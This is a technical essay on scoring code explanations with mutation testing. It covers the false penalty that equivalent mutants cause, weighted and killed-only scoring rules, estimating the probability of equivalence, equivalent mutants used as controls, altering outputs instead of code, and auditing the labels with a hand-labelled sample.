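Evaluators should finalize the mutants' labels before they score any explanation. If they check only the mutants an explanation accepted, which are the ones that lower its score, every non-equivalent mutant they wrongly label equivalent removes a failure, so these errors can only raise the score.

People make this mistake fairly often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* cites an experiment on four Cobol programs in which competent programmers misjudged 12% of the killable mutants and 33% of the equivalent ones. Suppose 1,000 mutants all behave differently from the original, an explanation rejects 800 of them, and the labellers wrongly call 12% of the mutants they check equivalent.

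| Which mutants the labellers check | Wrongly removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, before scoring | 96 rejected, 24 accepted | 704/880 = 80.0% |
| Only the 200 accepted | 24 accepted | 800/976 = 82.0% |
| Only the 200 accepted, with three independent labellers who can each remove a mutant | 64 accepted | 800/936 = 85.5% |

Checking only the accepted mutants also does not remove any credit for rejecting equivalent ones. Suppose the literal restatement of the C function wrongly said "whitespace character" where the code tests for a space, and the judge missed this error when checking the restatement against the original. The judge would accept M3 and reject M1, M2 and M4. Checking only M3 would change nothing, so the restatement would score 3/4, although only one of the two mutants that matter was rejected.

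Evaluators should not count a good explanation's acceptance of a mutant as evidence that the mutant is equivalent, because the explanation would then influence its own score. If a new test later kills an unresolved mutant, evaluators should relabel it as non-equivalent for every explanation and recompute all the scores.

### Four scores for one explanation

Each unresolved mutant can be given a weight of 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that it is equivalent to the original. Earlier, *q* stood for the rejection rate. This formula is a proposal, not a published method.

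weighted score = sum of (1 − *q*) over the rejected mutants / sum of (1 − *q*) over all mutants

A killed mutant has a *q* of 0 and counts in full, while a proved equivalent has a *q* of 1 and does not count.

For example, suppose a program has 20 mutants, of which 15 are killed, 2 are proved equivalent and 3 are unresolved, each with a *q* of 0.6. An explanation rejects 14 of the killed mutants and accepts everything else. The three unresolved mutants have a combined weight of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the weighted score is 14/16.2.

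| Rule | Score | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 20 | 14/20 = 0.70 | No mutant is equivalent | The full false penalty |
| Leave out the proved equivalents | 14/18 = 0.78 | All three unresolved mutants differ from the original | A false penalty for any that do not |
| Weight the unresolved mutants | 14/16.2 = 0.86 | The estimate of *q* is about right | A bad estimate, and a smaller false penalty |
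| Count only the killed mutants | 14/15 = 0.93 | The unresolved mutants can be ignored | Missing mistakes about corner cases |

This explanation accepted all three unresolved mutants, so its score would be 0.78 if all three differ from the original and 0.93 if all three are equivalent. That range is worth reporting next to the weighted score. The estimate of *q* has a modest effect because most of the mutants are killed. A *q* of 0.4 would give 0.83, and a *q* of 0.8 would give 0.90.

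Mutation testing researchers use both extremes. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) describes it as common practice to remove as many equivalent mutants as possible, for example by compiler comparison, and accept the rest as a threat to validity, which amounts to the second rule.

*Cerebro* (2021), a paper on selecting useful mutants, takes the opposite approach and assumes that every mutant still alive after extensive testing is equivalent. In its Java programs, tests killed 124,064 of 153,823 mutants, so the remaining 19% would be equivalent. Kushigian and colleagues estimated a median of 2.97% from hand labels. The programs and mutation operators differ, but further tests could probably have killed many of *Cerebro*'s surviving mutants.

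Killed-only scoring, as in *POSTCONDBENCH*, assumes only that leaving out surviving mutants does little harm, not that they are equivalent. Zhang and Zhai acknowledge that their exclusions may bias results for some behaviours, such as iterators and concurrency.

The weighted score reduces the false penalty but does not remove it. If all three unresolved mutants are equivalent, a perfect explanation of behaviour scores 15/16.2, or 0.93, while a literal one that rejects every mutant scores 1. The perfect explanation loses the full weight, 1 − *q*, of each equivalent mutant, so the worst mistake is to give such a mutant a *q* close to 0.

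Weights do not help with an all-or-nothing rule, because a perfect explanation would fail if any unresolved mutant were equivalent. Such a rule should only require an explanation to reject the killed mutants.

### Estimating the probability of equivalence

The best basis for *q* is a hand-labelled sample of mutants that survived the same checks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* provides an example. Tests killed 16,595 of 18,223 mutants written by players, and compiler comparison identified another 434 as equivalent. The researchers labelled 268 of the roughly 1,200 that remained, and their published percentages imply that about 51% of the remaining mutants were equivalent.

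A *q* of 0.6 is therefore plausible, but using one value for every program would often be wrong. The same percentages imply shares from 19% to 71% across the ten Java classes, though each figure comes from a small sample. Players also made some of the equivalent mutants on purpose, so the share could differ among surviving mutants generated by a tool.

Evaluators can use a model's verdict to adjust the estimate for each mutant. Suppose half of the unresolved mutants are equivalent, and the model has the 47% recall and 7.7% false-alarm rate measured at Meta. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "equivalent" raises *q*, the probability that the mutant is equivalent, from 0.50 to 0.86, and a verdict of "not equivalent" lowers it to 0.36. Those error rates came from easier mutants, so evaluators would need to remeasure them on their own hand-labelled survivors.

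Amorim et al. (2024), in *Reducing Manual Efforts in Equivalence Analysis in Mutation Tests*, suggest that a mutant is equivalent if no test kills it. This is not proof, so they also rank mutants by their behaviour during the tests, including how much each one changes the coverage. The ranking does not give probabilities, but evaluators could label some mutants from its top, middle and bottom and use a different *q* for each part.

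### Equivalent mutants as controls

With M1 and M2 removed, the three explanations of the C function score 2/2, 1/2 and 2/2, so the literal restatement still ties with the correct explanation. Keeping M1 and M2 as controls could separate the two. An explanation of behaviour should be consistent with a control, so an inconsistency suggests that the text restates the code.

| Explanation | M3 and M4 rejected | M1 and M2 accepted |
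|---|---|---|
| Correct ("counts the spaces") | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Plausible but wrong ("counts the leading whitespace") | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Literal restatement | 2/2 | 0/2 |

A judge who looks only at behaviour would accept M1 for the literal text too, which would raise its last entry to 1/2.

A rejected control could also mean that the judge reports mismatches too readily. Evaluators can test for this by hiding an unchanged copy of the original among the mutants. If the judge rejects the copy after already accepting the original, the error lies with the judge rather than the explanation.

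Most programs will have too few controls for a reliable result. If 3% of mutants are equivalent, a set of 20 will contain 0.6 on average. Tools could generate more controls by deliberately making the changes that the pattern rules of Kushigian and colleagues suppress. Even then, pooling controls from many programs to judge a model's general style is safer than penalizing one explanation for one rejection.

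*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* includes a player-written mutant of a function that returns `a` if `a > b` and `b` otherwise. The mutant tests `a >= b` instead, which makes no difference because returning either number gives the same result when they are equal. The explanation "It returns the larger number" fits both versions. So does "if a is greater than b, it returns a, and otherwise b", because every result it predicts is still right. A judge should reject the second explanation only if the task was to describe the comparison itself.

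An explanation sometimes needs to cover how code works as well as what it computes. A student who asks how an algorithm works needs the steps, and a programmer about to edit a loop may need its exact condition. The difference between `i != n` and `i < n` matters to anyone who plans to pass the C function a negative length. A method can also be part of a program's purpose. Some password checks are written to compare every character so that their running time does not reveal where the first difference is. A mutant that stops at the first difference gives the same answers but loses this protection, and a good explanation may well rule it out.

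The controls therefore have to match the prompt's level of detail. If the prompt asks for both the result and the method, the model could give them in separate parts, and only the part about the result should have to accept the controls.

### Altering outputs instead of code

Another option is to alter outputs instead of code, as *SpecRL* does. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) takes the same approach in Spec-Harness, a framework for evaluating specifications of Java methods. Spec-Harness starts with inputs paired with the outputs a correct program returned, and a postcondition should accept each pair. It then changes the output, for instance by adding to a number or deleting an array element, and the postcondition should reject the new pair. A solver decides each check, and undecided checks do not count.

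Every altered output differs from the recorded one, so there is no counterpart to an equivalent mutant. Equivalent code mutants, however, do cause false penalties in this field. In an example from Misu and colleagues, an exact postcondition scores only 0.94 because 2 of its 33 mutants are equivalent.

Spec-Harness tested 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted. About 65% of them accepted at least three-quarters of the recorded pairs, but only 40% ruled out at least three-quarters of the pairs with altered outputs. On 55 specifications, an existing score based on code mutants correlated more strongly with human ratings of completeness (0.72) than the score based on altered outputs did (0.45). However, only 27% of the detections behind the code-mutant score came from a postcondition ruling out a mutant. The rest were timeouts and other verification failures, so that score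 does not show which part of a specification needs fixing.

The same idea could work for prose. A judge would see the explanation, an input and an output, but no code, and decide whether the explanation allows that output. The C function returns 0 when given a tab followed by "a", with `n` equal to 2. The correct explanation allows 0 and rules out 1, while the wrong explanation does the reverse and fails both checks. The literal restatement passes both, but its wording gives it no advantage because the judge has no changed code to compare it with.

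As with tests, the inputs have to be good enough. The method also cannot check an explanation's claims about the algorithm, running time or purpose of the code. The judge has to work out the right output from the explanation, which is easy for a count of spaces but unreliable for something like a checksum.

Misu and colleagues note that altered outputs cannot expose the weakness of a postcondition that only lists every result in a small domain. For example, "It returns −1, 0 or 1" rules out an altered output of 5 but does not specify when each result occurs.

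The false penalty returns for tasks with several correct outputs, because the Spec-Harness score counts every altered output as wrong. For example, swapping two of the points that `k_closest` returns gives another correct answer, but a correct explanation would lose a mark for allowing it. Evaluators could avoid this by only making changes that produce an incorrect output, such as replacing one of the points with a more distant one.

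### Auditing a sample

Whichever rule evaluators choose, they can estimate the remaining false penalty by hand-labelling a random sample of the unresolved mutants that explanations accepted. Because they use this estimate only to report or correct an average, checking only accepted mutants does not inflate any single explanation's score.

Suppose 1,000 programs like the one in the worked case each have one explanation. Together, the programs have 15,000 killed mutants, 2,000 proved equivalents and 3,000 unresolved mutants, and the explanations accept 2,400 of the unresolved ones. Labellers check 100 of those 2,400, at most one per program because equivalent mutants tend to cluster, and find 55 equivalent. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 45% to 64%. An estimated 1,320 or so of the 2,400 accepted mutants are therefore equivalent, with an interval from 1,086 to 1,545.

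| How the unresolved mutants count | Average false penalty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 7.3 points | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| With a weight of 0.4 | 3.3 points | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Not at all | 0 | None |

The last rule bases the score only on killed mutants, so it ignores the other 1,080 accepted mutants, which are real mistakes by the explanations.

Kushigian and colleagues report an average of five minutes per mutant, so labelling 100 mutants takes a little over eight hours. They cite earlier estimates of up to 15 minutes, which would make it 25 hours. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many labels, or roughly 33 hours at five minutes each.

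The labellers should not see the explanations, and they should try to write a test that kills each mutant. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a mutant is equivalent. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, 775 mutants survived a test that a player had written specifically to kill them, and 334 of those (43%) were not equivalent.

Labelling mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If the labellers made mistakes at the same rates as in the Cobol experiment, finding 55% equivalent would imply a true share of about 78%, well outside the interval. Having two people label every mutant and discuss their disagreements would reduce this risk. The labelling would take about 17 hours for 100 mutants, plus the time for discussion.
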